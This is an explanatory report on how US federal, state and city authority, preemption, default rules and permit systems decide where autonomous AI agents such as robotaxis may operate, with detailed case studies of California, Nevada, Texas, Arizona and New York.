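# How city, state and national authority decides where autonomous AI agents are allowed first

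## Agents, settings and layers of government

An autonomous AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and programs that renew prescriptions or submit forms for a user. In the United States, the national government, states, counties and cities share the power to decide where such agents may operate. Each layer of government controls different things, and a higher layer can sometimes override a lower one. The same job may therefore be legal for an agent in one place and illegal a few miles away.

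### Agents and the settings they work in

A passenger in a driverless taxi enters a destination, and the software then chooses the route, lane and speed and how to respond to a cyclist ahead. Company staff may monitor the car remotely, and the car may request their help in unusual situations, but nobody approves each maneuver. A software agent does something similar in a web browser. When a user asks it to buy a replacement part for a dishwasher, it compares sellers, fills in the address and pays. It can also file an expense claim. A chatbot that only recommends a seller falls outside the definition, because the user still does the buying.

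Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous AI agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, traces one common test to a standard textbook by Russell and Norvig. Under this test, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge and not on what it perceives for itself. That would exclude a bank's standing order, which pays the same sum every month whatever happens. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead grade agents from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change the world around it), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). They gave a taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a 4 for autonomy, a 4 for efficacy and a 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 language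 model that could operate a browser, scored 3 on all of these. Newer models have long since replaced it, so the gap in scores matters less than the fact that there is more than one way to judge how dangerous an agent is.

Their autonomy scale borrows from the car industry's, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself anywhere). Most commercial driverless services run at Level 4. A Level 4 car needs no human input while it is inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside that domain, the car must bring itself to a low-risk state or hand control to a person.

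A setting is a place or kind of work where an agent may be allowed, such as city streets, freeways or prescription renewals. A self-driving car's operational design domain describes what engineers think the car can handle, but governments admit or refuse agents by setting, so a car may be capable of driving on a freeway without being allowed there. Danger also depends on the pairing of agent and setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once someone gives it new tools or a new environment. A model that drafts a prescription for a doctor to sign poses a smaller risk than the same model sending the prescription straight to a pharmacy.

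### Who regulates a car, and who regulates its driver

In the United States, authority over ordinary cars has long been divided fairly clearly among the levels of government. The national government regulates vehicles through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, which writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for such things as brakes, seat belts and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own compliance before they sell a car, and NHTSA can investigate afterward and require a recall. States regulate drivers. They license people, register vehicles, write traffic laws, run inspections and set the rules on insurance and liability. Cities manage the streets and share enforcement with the state.

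This division of authority depends on the car and the driver being separate, but in a driverless taxi the software is both equipment and driver. When a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic, and a member of Congress raised the incident at a hearing (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The incident could be called a product defect (a federal matter), bad driving (a state matter) or an obstructed street (a city matter), and each description seems fair.

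NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated driving systems 2.0 best practices for state legislatures*, urged states to let the US Department of Transportation alone regulate the safety design and performance of automated driving. State highway officials broadly accept that the national government should regulate the design, construction and performance of vehicles. They also hold, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, that state and local governments should remain the primary authorities on the rules of the road. Neither position settles who should regulate how a driverless car drives, because whether it obeys the rules of the road depends on how engineers designed it.

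For now, states set most of the rules for automated driving, largely because the national government has not. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in late 2024 that no federal standard explicitly set out how an automated driving system must perform, and that states may set their own standards where no federal one exists (*Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands*). By June 2025, 34 states had enacted laws related to automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). These laws differ on whether a company needs a permit and whether a backup driver must sit in the car.

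In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation released a national strategy that promises the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency, according to its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The strategy is only guidance and creates no binding obligations, the lawyer Fischer (2026) told clients in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. State law on driving competence therefore remains in place at least until the department turns the promise into a rule.

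### When a higher government's law wins

Preemption is the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's law. For federal law the basis is the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer written for Congress, describe how courts sort the cases:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a certain matter.
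- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the national interest in it so dominant, that courts infer no room for state rules, even rules that agree with federal law. Nuclear safety and aircraft noise are examples.
- Conflict preemption: nobody could obey both laws at once, or the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to achieve.

Federal car law expressly limits state and local vehicle standards. Where a federal safety standard is in effect, a state "or a political subdivision of a State", meaning a city or county, may keep its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if it is identical to the federal one. This limit does not apply where no federal standard exists. A new federal standard for driving competence could therefore override some state rules on the day it takes effect, and Smith warns that this could happen even if regulators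 did not intend it.

The reason a state gives for a law can also affect whether the law survives. California once barred new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied that there was somewhere to put the spent fuel. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. The Supreme Court let the law stand because states were barred from regulating nuclear safety, but California had acted out of concern for the economics of power generation. The Court has since narrowed the cases in which it looks at motive, so a safety rule presented as something else may not survive.

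Higher laws can also set either a floor, which lets lower governments be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. It can be hard to tell which one a federal rule sets, as two Supreme Court cases about car safety show. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulations let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a plaintiff argued under state law that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. The Court rejected the claim because regulators had wanted a mix of devices on the road, so that costs would fall and the public would get used to airbags gradually, and a state verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that aim. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the regulation let carmakers choose between two types of rear seat belt. The Court allowed the state claim because the choice rested on fairly minor concerns about design and cost and was not a significant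 aim of the rule. The two regulations look much alike on paper, but the first worked as a ceiling and the second as a floor. Smith calls the pair "notoriously incongruent", and a company or state legislature planning around a new federal rule may not learn which kind it faces until someone sues.

### Why a city has only the powers its state allows

States have more authority over cities than the national government has over states, because the Constitution reserves powers to the states, while American cities get theirs from the state. The strict version of this idea is Dillon's Rule, named after the Iowa judge John F. Dillon, who set it out in an 1868 case. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Dillon's rule*, a city may use only the powers that the state expressly granted, those that the grant fairly implies, and those that are indispensable to the city's purposes, not just convenient.

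In the late 1800s, cities had to ask state legislatures for permission to do nearly everything, and those legislatures met only for short sessions every other year. Many states responded in the early 1900s with home rule, a broad delegation of authority to local governments, according to the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 delegation of power*. Home rule varies in strength. In Kansas, cities hold it directly from the people, while counties have it only by statute, according to *Resources Local Government Authority* (2024), a guide from MARC, the Kansas City region's planning council. Where home rule rests on statute alone, the legislature can rewrite it. Even where home rule is strong, courts decide which matters are local and which concern the whole state, and a state can still pass a law that nullifies a city ordinance.

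A city that dislikes driverless taxis may therefore find that the state has already settled the matter. In November 2026, local transportation officials in San Diego called for more local control over how driverless vehicles operate, after a ban on Waymo's cars on California freeways and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The decision was largely outside their authority.

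### Two default rules

A default rule is the law that applies when nobody has decided. It can make an activity lawful until some government forbids it, or unlawful until some government approves it. For example, a carmaker certifies its own compliance and starts selling, while the maker of a new brand-name drug must first run extensive clinical tests and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

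The national government mostly allows driverless cars by default. Smith stresses that they are lawful under existing federal statutes, although NHTSA can still investigate them and pursue recalls. But many federal standards assume a human driver, with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and NHTSA has only begun to rewrite them. A vehicle that departs from those standards is prohibited by default and needs an exemption. Most Level 4 services have avoided this problem by keeping the steering wheel.

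States and cities add defaults of their own. In Washington, D.C., whose council legislates much as a state legislature would, a driverless car must have a driver on board, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Several companies test there while they wait for the law to change, and in July 2026 a council committee held a hearing on a bill that would create permits. Bills on driverless vehicles have also failed in several states, including Minnesota and Oregon, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Companies were already testing robotaxis on the streets of Minneapolis and Portland, and both cities were trying to write ordinances to govern them. Without new state laws, the cars could enter those two cities, at least for testing, before the cities had rules for them, whereas in D.C. a person must stay behind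 the wheel unless the companies can get the law changed.

The legal default usually matters more than any single permit, because a permit covers one company in one place and the default covers every case that no one has decided. Legislatures leave most matters undecided. Apart from minor funding provisions, Congress has never passed a law specific to automated driving. The default also determines who has to produce evidence, and when. If driverless cars are lawful until someone objects, a regulator must find a defect in cars already on the road, whereas a company that needs approval must make its case before the first ride. Who benefits from delay also depends on the default. Axios reports that unions worried about drivers' jobs have blocked bills in many states. Blocking bills keeps robotaxis out where the law forbids them, but probably just leaves them unregulated where the law doesn't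 address them.

The defaults set by each layer of government apply together. A driverless taxi may be lawful under federal rules, need a state permit (as it does in California) and face no city rule. It can run only when every layer with the power to refuse has agreed or stayed silent. Preemption removes a layer that could refuse. A draft of the Self Drive Act, one of several bills before Congress, would stop states and cities from regulating vehicles for which the maker has filed a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

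### Risk or authority

Autonomous agents have been allowed in some settings years before others. The order may depend on the risk in each setting or on who has the authority to refuse them.

Officials usually point to risk to explain which agents are allowed first. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe risk-proportionate regulation, the approach behind the European Union's AI Act, in which safeguards increase with the expected danger. If governments admitted agents that way, systems that can do little damage, or whose mistakes are easy to undo, would be allowed first everywhere, and those able to cause irreversible physical harm would come last. If the order depends instead on who has authority, an agent should arrive early where it is permitted by default or where one willing government can decide for the rest, and late where several bodies each hold a veto, regardless of how dangerous the agent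 is.

Risk and authority are hard to separate as explanations because authority sometimes follows risk. Drugs, for example, presumably need approval in advance because untested ones can kill people. Companies' choices complicate the comparison further, since an operator may skip a city because snow is outside its cars' operational design domain, even though no government has refused permission. The useful evidence comes from cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes. Robotaxis carry passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, while the law in Washington, D.C., requires a driver. Washington's different streets and worse winters might justify some caution, but the requirement also applies when the roads are dry and quiet.

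## Finding out whose consent a deployment needs

An operator can work out whose consent it needs in four steps. First, it describes the exact act the agent will perform, because a small change in the description can bring in another agency or remove one. Second, it lists every body with power over that act and finds each body's default rule. Third, it separates the consents it must collect together from the places that can substitute for one another. Fourth, it searches for old rules that assume a human is present.

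### Name the exact act

In September 2026, Tesla was driving Cybercabs around Manhattan and Brooklyn without having told the city's transportation department beforehand. Each car had a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat, and the department decided that Tesla needed no permit (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Waymo had also tested in New York with a person behind the wheel at all times, but it needed permits from both the city and the state, filed 10 reports and met city officials more than 20 times.

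The software made the difference, though a pedestrian would have seen much the same thing in both cases. Tesla was testing a Level 2 system, which assists a human who must pay constant attention and be ready to take over. Waymo's Level 4 system can do all the driving itself.

A usable description of the act covers how much of the task the software does, whether someone on the spot can take over, whether the public rides along, whether riders pay, and which roads the car uses. Any of these can change whose consent is needed. In New York, companies can get exemptions from a driving rule for testing but cannot launch a commercial service, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026). For software agents, the line may fall between preparing something and sending it, so a regulator may care when an agent submits an insurance claim but not when it fills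 one in.

### List the bodies and their default rules

A robotaxi service may need consent from the national vehicle regulator, the state motor vehicle department and the city. It may also need consent from the state's paid transport agency, if the state has a separate one, and from whoever owns the land where trips start and end. If the default rule forbids an act and no agency has the power to waive it, the legislature has to pass a new statute. In New York, no agency could have given Waymo the permission that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in the state budget, which would have allowed commercial robotaxis outside New York City. She dropped the proposal in February 2026.

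Each default rule needs a date, because defaults change. Baker Donelson's *Autonomous Vehicle Statutes and Regulations*, a law firm's survey last updated in October 2026, lists two recent reversals. Texas created an authorization program for commercial driverless vehicles in 2025 and could enforce it from May 28, 2026, so companies now need an approval there that they didn't need before. Washington, D.C., repealed its general permission for autonomous vehicles and kept only the provision for testing.

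Conditions matter as much as the default. In *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a research note for Connecticut's legislature, Tenley Smith (2026) counted 38 states whose laws address liability coverage for autonomous vehicles. No state sets a minimum above $10 million, an expense but hardly an obstacle for a large company. Other conditions can shut out one company but not its rival. A New Jersey bill would require driverless cars to carry cameras plus at least two additional sensors, which would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only service, according to Axios' *Writing robotaxi rules in real time* (2026). Two operators in the same city may therefore need separate maps of where they can deploy.

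### Separate what must be combined from what can be swapped

Some deployments need consent from more than one agency. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy autonomous vehicles. When it issued such permits to Waymo and Cruise, the California DMV (2021) noted that commercial passenger service also requires approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. Either agency can therefore prevent a company from carrying paying riders.

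A company that is refused in one place can often deploy in another. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* counts 26 states that allowed full deployment of autonomous vehicles as of April 2026. Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* reports that when New York's plan collapsed, Waymo still had a list of about 20 cities for 2026, including Dallas, Orlando, Nashville and London. Dallas can replace New York for a company that wants revenue and driving data, but not for someone in Albany who wants a ride home.

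A company can also avoid needing a consent by changing the agent instead of moving to another place. For example, a company that keeps the steering wheel in its self-driving car does not need the federal exemption. Before seeking a consent that is hard to get, it is worth checking whether a cheap change to the agent would make it unnecessary.

### Search for rules written for people

Legislatures wrote most traffic and professional law when only a human could do the work, so these rules may block an agent without mentioning one. New York's section 1226 (*Control of steering mechanism*, New York State Senate) forbids anyone to operate a moving motor vehicle "without having at least one hand" on the steering mechanism, with an allowance for prosthetic devices. Testers of self-driving vehicles need an exemption from this rule. A federal rule about setting out warning triangles, also written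 with a person in mind, is an obstacle for driverless trucks.

The remedy is a legal audit, a search for every statute and regulation that could apply "adversely or ambiguously" to the agent. Robohub's *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots* (2017) credits the drafters of a Georgia bill with a thoughtful attempt at one for their state. *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014) attempted one for the whole country, covering a 1949 treaty on road traffic, federal vehicle regulations and the vehicle codes of all fifty states. Auditors in other fields can use the same method with search terms such as "signature", "licensed person" or "in the presence of".

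The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2025), a pending bill, shows how many old rules a review of the law can find. It would exempt fully autonomous vehicles from the rule that drivers keep one hand on the wheel, and waive equipment rules that matter only to human drivers. It would also count the driving system as a licensed driver and deem it to perform electronically every physical act the law requires of a driver. The bill would make one state agency the sole state authority and bar local governments from adding requirements, except that cities of five million or more could still write their own rules. Only New York City is that large, so if the bill passed, a deployment there could still need the city's consent, while one in Buffalo would not.

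### Why one place is slow and somewhere is fast

A place opens when the last consent it needs arrives, and a setting first opens when any one place does. Suppose one state's three consents arrive in months 3, 8 and 14, and another's in months 9, 10 and 11. The first state opens in month 14 and the second in month 11, so the setting first opens in month 11. Getting the first state's month-3 consent sooner would not change either state's date. If every state also needs a national consent, and it arrives in month 20, neither state opens before then.

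The DMV approved a wider operating area for Waymo on November 21, 2025, but Waymo still needed the utilities commission's approval for San Diego, as CBS News reported. The commission gave it in August 2026, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Waymo attached the DMV's approval to its filing with the commission, and when one application builds on another like this, the waiting times add up instead of overlapping.

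The same logic works with probabilities. The figures that follow are invented to show the mechanism. If each consent independently has probability p of arriving within a year, and each place requires n consents, a given place opens within the year with probability pⁿ. With m places, at least one opens with probability 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. The table sets p at 50%, with three consents per state.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of opening within a year |
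|---|---|---|
| One state | 0.5³ | 12.5% |
| At least one of 50 states | 1 − 0.875⁵⁰ | 99.9% |
| A single national consent, nothing else | 0.5 | 50% |
| A national consent on top of the state consents | 0.5 × 0.999 | about 50% |

Any particular state will probably stay closed, but the setting will almost certainly open in at least one. If a national consent replaces the state consents, the setting is far more likely to open everywhere but less likely to open anywhere at all. If national consent is required in addition to state consent, the chance that the setting opens anywhere is at most about 50%, however many states are willing.

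Sah and Stiglitz (1985) derived the general formula in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* while studying how organizations of fallible people choose among good and bad projects. An organization rejects more good projects when every reviewer must approve, and accepts more bad ones when any one reviewer can approve. A second required review is worth more when bad projects are common or when their losses are large compared with the gains from good ones, which is a reason to require more consents in dangerous settings.

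Their formula also gives the chance that an agent that should not be on the road gets approved. If each body approves such an agent 20% of the time, a single national reviewer lets it through 20% of the time, while at least one of fifty states, each requiring three consents, lets it through 33% of the time. If each body approves it only 10% of the time, the figures are 10% for the national reviewer and 5% for the states. Under these assumptions, the fifty-state system screens out bad agents better than one national reviewer only if each body is fairly good at spotting them. The model overstates the risk from the states because it assumes one approval launches the project for the whole organization, whereas a state that admits a bad agent exposes mainly its own residents.

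The public policy scholars Pressman and Wildavsky used a similar calculation to argue that federal programs, which need many approvals, should rarely succeed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found that their result depended on its assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case. The same warnings apply here. For one thing, a rejected applicant can usually apply again. If each consent has a fresh 50% chance every year, the probability that a state requiring three consents will open is 12.5% in the first year and 67% within three years.

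### When decisions are not independent

The 99.9% figure assumes that fifty states decide independently. If they all copy one leader, the chance that at least one allows the agents falls back to 12.5%. If they form five blocs whose members always decide alike, the chance is 49%. Copying also gives more power to the state the others follow, because they repeat its approval or refusal.

American states seem likely to move together. Union opposition has already blocked bills on driverless vehicles in many of them, and states borrow one another's legal vocabulary. The Georgia and New York bills, for example, use the same engineering standard for levels of automation. Shared definitions make a law easier to copy once one state has passed it, though they don't make legislators agree.

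Linked decisions within a single state help the applicant. If three agencies must all approve and each has a 50% chance of doing so, the state's chance of opening is 12.5% when they decide independently and 50% when they always agree. An applicant therefore gains from getting a state's agencies to rely on each other's work, but loses when a refusal in one state persuades another to refuse.

A company can also link the outcomes in different states. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV restricted Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order had no force in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all of its freeway markets, as Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Those markets were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's (2026) *Waymo pauses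 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A shock like this has much the same effect as a missing national consent. If there is a 20% chance each year that some event stops an agent everywhere, the chance of an opening that year can't exceed 80%, however many states are willing.

The formula also leaves out that companies choose where to apply. A company that applies in only five average states has a 49% chance of opening in at least one of them. If it picks five friendly states, where each consent is 80% likely, the chance is 97%. Applying in five well-chosen states is nearly as good as applying in fifty average ones, which is probably why companies can tolerate refusals in large markets. An early opening also proves less when the company chose the place. The first place to open may have the easiest roads or the most relaxed officials, and we can't tell which from the date alone.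 A company with weak safety evidence gains the most from finding relaxed officials.

### Where these maps usually go wrong

The landowner's consent is probably the one most often overlooked. A driverless taxi with every state approval may still need permission to pick up passengers at an airport, where the airport operator acts as a landlord, or to wait in a shopping center's parking lot. Public permits rarely address private land. The taxi company can check who owns the pickup and drop-off points for each trip, and then who owns the places where the car charges and parks.

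Another mistake is to assume that the law's silence means permission, though in theory it often does. Smith (2013) wrote in a post on the legality of automated vehicles that "an invention is not illegal simply because it is new", and his later article started from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, but both titles contain the word "probably". In remarks that Stanford CIS reproduced in *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith said the answer depends on interpretation or on how officials choose to enforce the law. A state that supports automated driving may conclude that existing law already allows it, and a resistant state will probably reach the opposite conclusion from similar words. An operator relying on silence should find out who would enforce the rule and ask for that body's reading in writing, though the operator may not like the answer.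 Tesla didn't ask in New York, and the department contacted the company only after officials spotted the cars.

Operators also tend to overlook that a consent can expire or be narrowed. Waymo's testing permit in New York City, for example, ran only through March 31, 2026. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let the DMV impose targeted restrictions for public safety, and by November it had barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after the company's cars repeatedly entered construction zones. Montana lets its transportation department adopt rules limiting automated commercial vehicles when road conditions are dangerous.

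A place closes to an operator as soon as any required consent is withdrawn. If each of three bodies independently has a 5% chance of suspending its consent in a given year, the operator has an 86% chance of running without interruption for one year and a 46% chance for five. Regaining consent can be harder than getting it the first time. Before its driverless cars return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In the meantime, the company planned to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, which is a different activity from driverless operation.

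## Getting a state permit for driverless taxis

California probably has the most detailed permit system for driverless taxis in the United States, and two agencies run it. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers for money, decides whether the cars may take riders and charge fares. Nevada, Texas and Arizona have less demanding rules, which differ from state to state.

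### The motor vehicle department's three permits

California's legislature allowed testing with a driver on board in 2012, and in April 2018 the DMV began to accept applications for cars with nobody at the wheel. The department now issues three permits:

- Testing with a driver: a trained employee sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The permit is good for any public road in the state.
- Testing without a driver: the car drives itself with nobody at the wheel, but only inside the operational design domain that the DMV approved for that company.
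- Deployment: the company may sell its service to the public, again only inside an approved domain.

To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer tells the DMV where and under what conditions its cars are designed to drive, and certifies that they can obey the rules of the road. The DMV issues the permit once it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A company that wants to expand its area must amend its application and get a new approval.

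The domains differ a great deal. According to the California DMV's (2026) permit lists, AutoMo may test driverless cars in several San Francisco neighborhoods at any hour, at up to 35 mph, but in Sunnyvale only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. WeRide may test in San Jose and Santa Clara by day. Mercedes-Benz has a deployment permit for freeways, but only in daytime and at up to 40 mph, which in practice means traffic jams. Its system is also Level 3, so a human must be ready to take the wheel. Waymo's domain is far wider, covering every type of road, every speed limit and every hour of the day, and excluding only widespread snow or ice on the road, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Waymo decides how much of that domain to use on any given day.

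In California, fewer companies hold each successive permit. In October 2026, 26 companies could test with a driver. By early November, six could test without one and four could deploy. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), written for a June hearing, put the number allowed to test with a driver at 36, down from a peak of 58. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The committee's paper put the driverless share at 4.192 million.

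| Permit | Holders, autumn 2026 | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 26 | About 5 million, December 2024 to November 2025 |
| Testing without a driver | 6 | 4.2 million, same period |
| Deployment | 4 | 61.5 million by Waymo alone, 2023 to September 2025 |

Waymo's cars carried passengers for 32.3 million of those 61.5 million miles and presumably drove the rest empty, on the way to a pickup or a depot.

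Since April 2026, new rules have required companies to work through the permits in order. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each phase requires 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car, plus a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Vehicles that stay below 25 mph need only 10,000 miles with a driver.

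The 50,000 miles required in each testing phase will catch cars that fail often but can miss rarer faults. If a fault occurs at random, on average once every 100,000 miles, the chance of driving 50,000 miles without meeting it is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The chance of missing it across both phases is e^(−1), or 37%. Waymo's California fleet averaged about 61,000 miles a day between 2023 and September 2025, so a fleet of that size would meet the same fault about every other day. The mileage rule provides almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers in the United States cover tens of millions of miles for each one. For rare failures, the DMV has to rely on the safety case, which the company writes.

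The rule can still hold back a company that hasn't driven enough test miles. Tesla reported 562 autonomous test miles to California between 2016 and 2019 and none afterward, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. It has only the permit for testing with a driver, and it would need almost ninety times its reported mileage to finish the first phase.

### The utilities commission's approval

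The utilities commission has four programs of its own, two pilots and two deployment programs. Companies may carry the public in all four but may charge fares only in the deployment programs. Each type has one version with a safety driver and one without. Waymo entered its first program in July 2019 and its last, which allows paid rides with no driver, in August 2023.

The commission reviews the passenger service and leaves the driving to the DMV. An applicant for driverless service must hold the DMV's deployment permit, carry insurance and submit a passenger safety plan. In the plan, the applicant explains how riders, including those who are blind or use wheelchairs, will find the right car, reach a person during the trip and get help if somebody hostile approaches. Companies apply by advice letter, a written request that utilities also file with the commission. The commissioners review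 a company's first application. Staff review later changes that materially affect the safety plan, and check only whether the new plan meets the rules the commissioners have already set.

Waymo has been through this four times. The dates come from the commission's August 2026 decision.

| Area | DMV approval | Waymo's filing | Commission's approval | Days at the commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
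| San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | Before filing | Dec. 12, 2022 | Aug. 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | Jan. 11, 2024 | Jan. 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Bay Area, including San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| San Diego, Sacramento and other areas | Nov. 21, 2025 | Jan. 28, 2026 | Aug. 14, 2026 | 198 |

The commission approved Waymo's latest expansion 266 days after the DMV did. Waymo took 68 of those days to file, though it had filed within nine days on the previous two occasions. Staff then took three months to send questions. They asked how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars, and what it would do for riders when something disrupted the whole fleet, as a blackout in San Francisco had done in December 2025. Waymo answered in two weeks, and approval took another three months. Waymo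 had told CBS News that it would carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, and it got permission to charge them on August 14. An applicant can't control how fast staff work, but it can file promptly and answer the questions raised by its own recent incidents before staff ask.

Two bodies protested Waymo's application, while 29 letters supported it. San Diego's transit agency warned that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, argued that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade, and wanted local governments to have a say. Its taxicab advisory committee was worried about drivers' jobs. Staff rejected both protests without deciding whether these concerns were justified. Under the commission's rules, a protest can be based on errors in the application or a breach of existing orders, but it can't reopen a policy that the commissioners have settled. The commissioners had already declined to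 give cities a veto. Staff referred the question of safe driving to the DMV and the other concerns to a separate rulemaking on policy for autonomous vehicles. The transit agency's warning about stalled cars therefore had no effect on whether the service opened in San Diego.

A company can have a deployment permit from the California DMV while still in the pilot stage at the California Public Utilities Commission. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is on the DMV's deployment list, but the commission's undated list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, shows it only in the pilot programs and Waymo as the only company in active driverless deployment. When Zoox started in Santa Monica in November 2026, it offered rides only to employees and their families and friends (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). Nuro also has a DMV deployment permit but only recently joined the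 commission's pilot program for cars with a safety driver, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*.

### Nevada, Texas and Arizona

Nevada limits the number of cars each company may run. On August 20, 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to carry paying passengers in fully autonomous vehicles, but only in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

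Even with an order, a company needs a permit before it can start service. Before the authority issues one, its staff check that the company has met the conditions, which include inspection papers, insurance, a filing of fares and a 24-hour contact for emergency crews. Service must then start within 120 days. A company that wants to change its area or operating limits needs the authority's approval again, and picking up passengers at the Las Vegas airport requires separate consent from the county.

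Unlike a mileage rule, a fleet cap limits how much harm a hidden fault can do before somebody notices, but only if the cap is low enough to restrict the fleet's size. Tesla's 5,000 cars in one Nevada county would outnumber the 3,871 vehicles that Waymo recalled nationwide in June 2026. The companies' caps may differ because they asked for different numbers. Experience with driverless service can't explain the difference, since Waymo has far more than Tesla. Tesla has permission for thousands of driverless cars in Nevada but has not earned permission to test even one in neighboring California.

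Until recently, Texas did not require a permit for driverless taxis. Under a 2017 law, a driverless car could operate if it met conditions such as having insurance and a recording device and being able to obey traffic law. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin under that law in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat. The 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, keeps those conditions and also requires any company that carries passengers or goods without a driver to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The company must attest that its vehicles meet the conditions and can stop safely on their own if the system fails. It must also file a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars. Texas does not require a minimum number of test miles. The main change is that the state can now restrict or suspend a company's authorization if it finds that the company's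 cars endanger the public.

Arizona requires even less, and it does not review a safety case before driverless cars start operating. Governor Doug Ducey's 2018 executive order, much of which the legislature later wrote into statute, requires a company to certify in writing that its cars meet federal standards or have an exemption, carry insurance, can follow traffic law and can reach a low-risk condition on their own. To charge fares, the company also needs an ordinary ride-hailing permit.

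Even so, Arizona can act quickly after a failure. In March 2018 an Uber test car, with a safety driver at the wheel, struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Ducey suspended the company's testing eight days later.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, about three years before it could charge for them in San Francisco. Arizona's lighter procedure surely accounts for some of that gap. Phoenix also has wide streets, little rain and no steep hills, so the engineers may well have chosen it first whatever the rules were. The permit dates alone can't show how much each factor mattered.

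### When the bill fails

In New York, driverless taxis need the legislature's approval. Governor Hochul dropped her robotaxi proposal after her office concluded that it lacked support among legislators. Taxi drivers and transport unions had campaigned against it. The safety arguments were never put to an agency that could evaluate them the way California's DMV evaluates an application, so Waymo could not improve its chances by driving more test miles or writing a better safety case.

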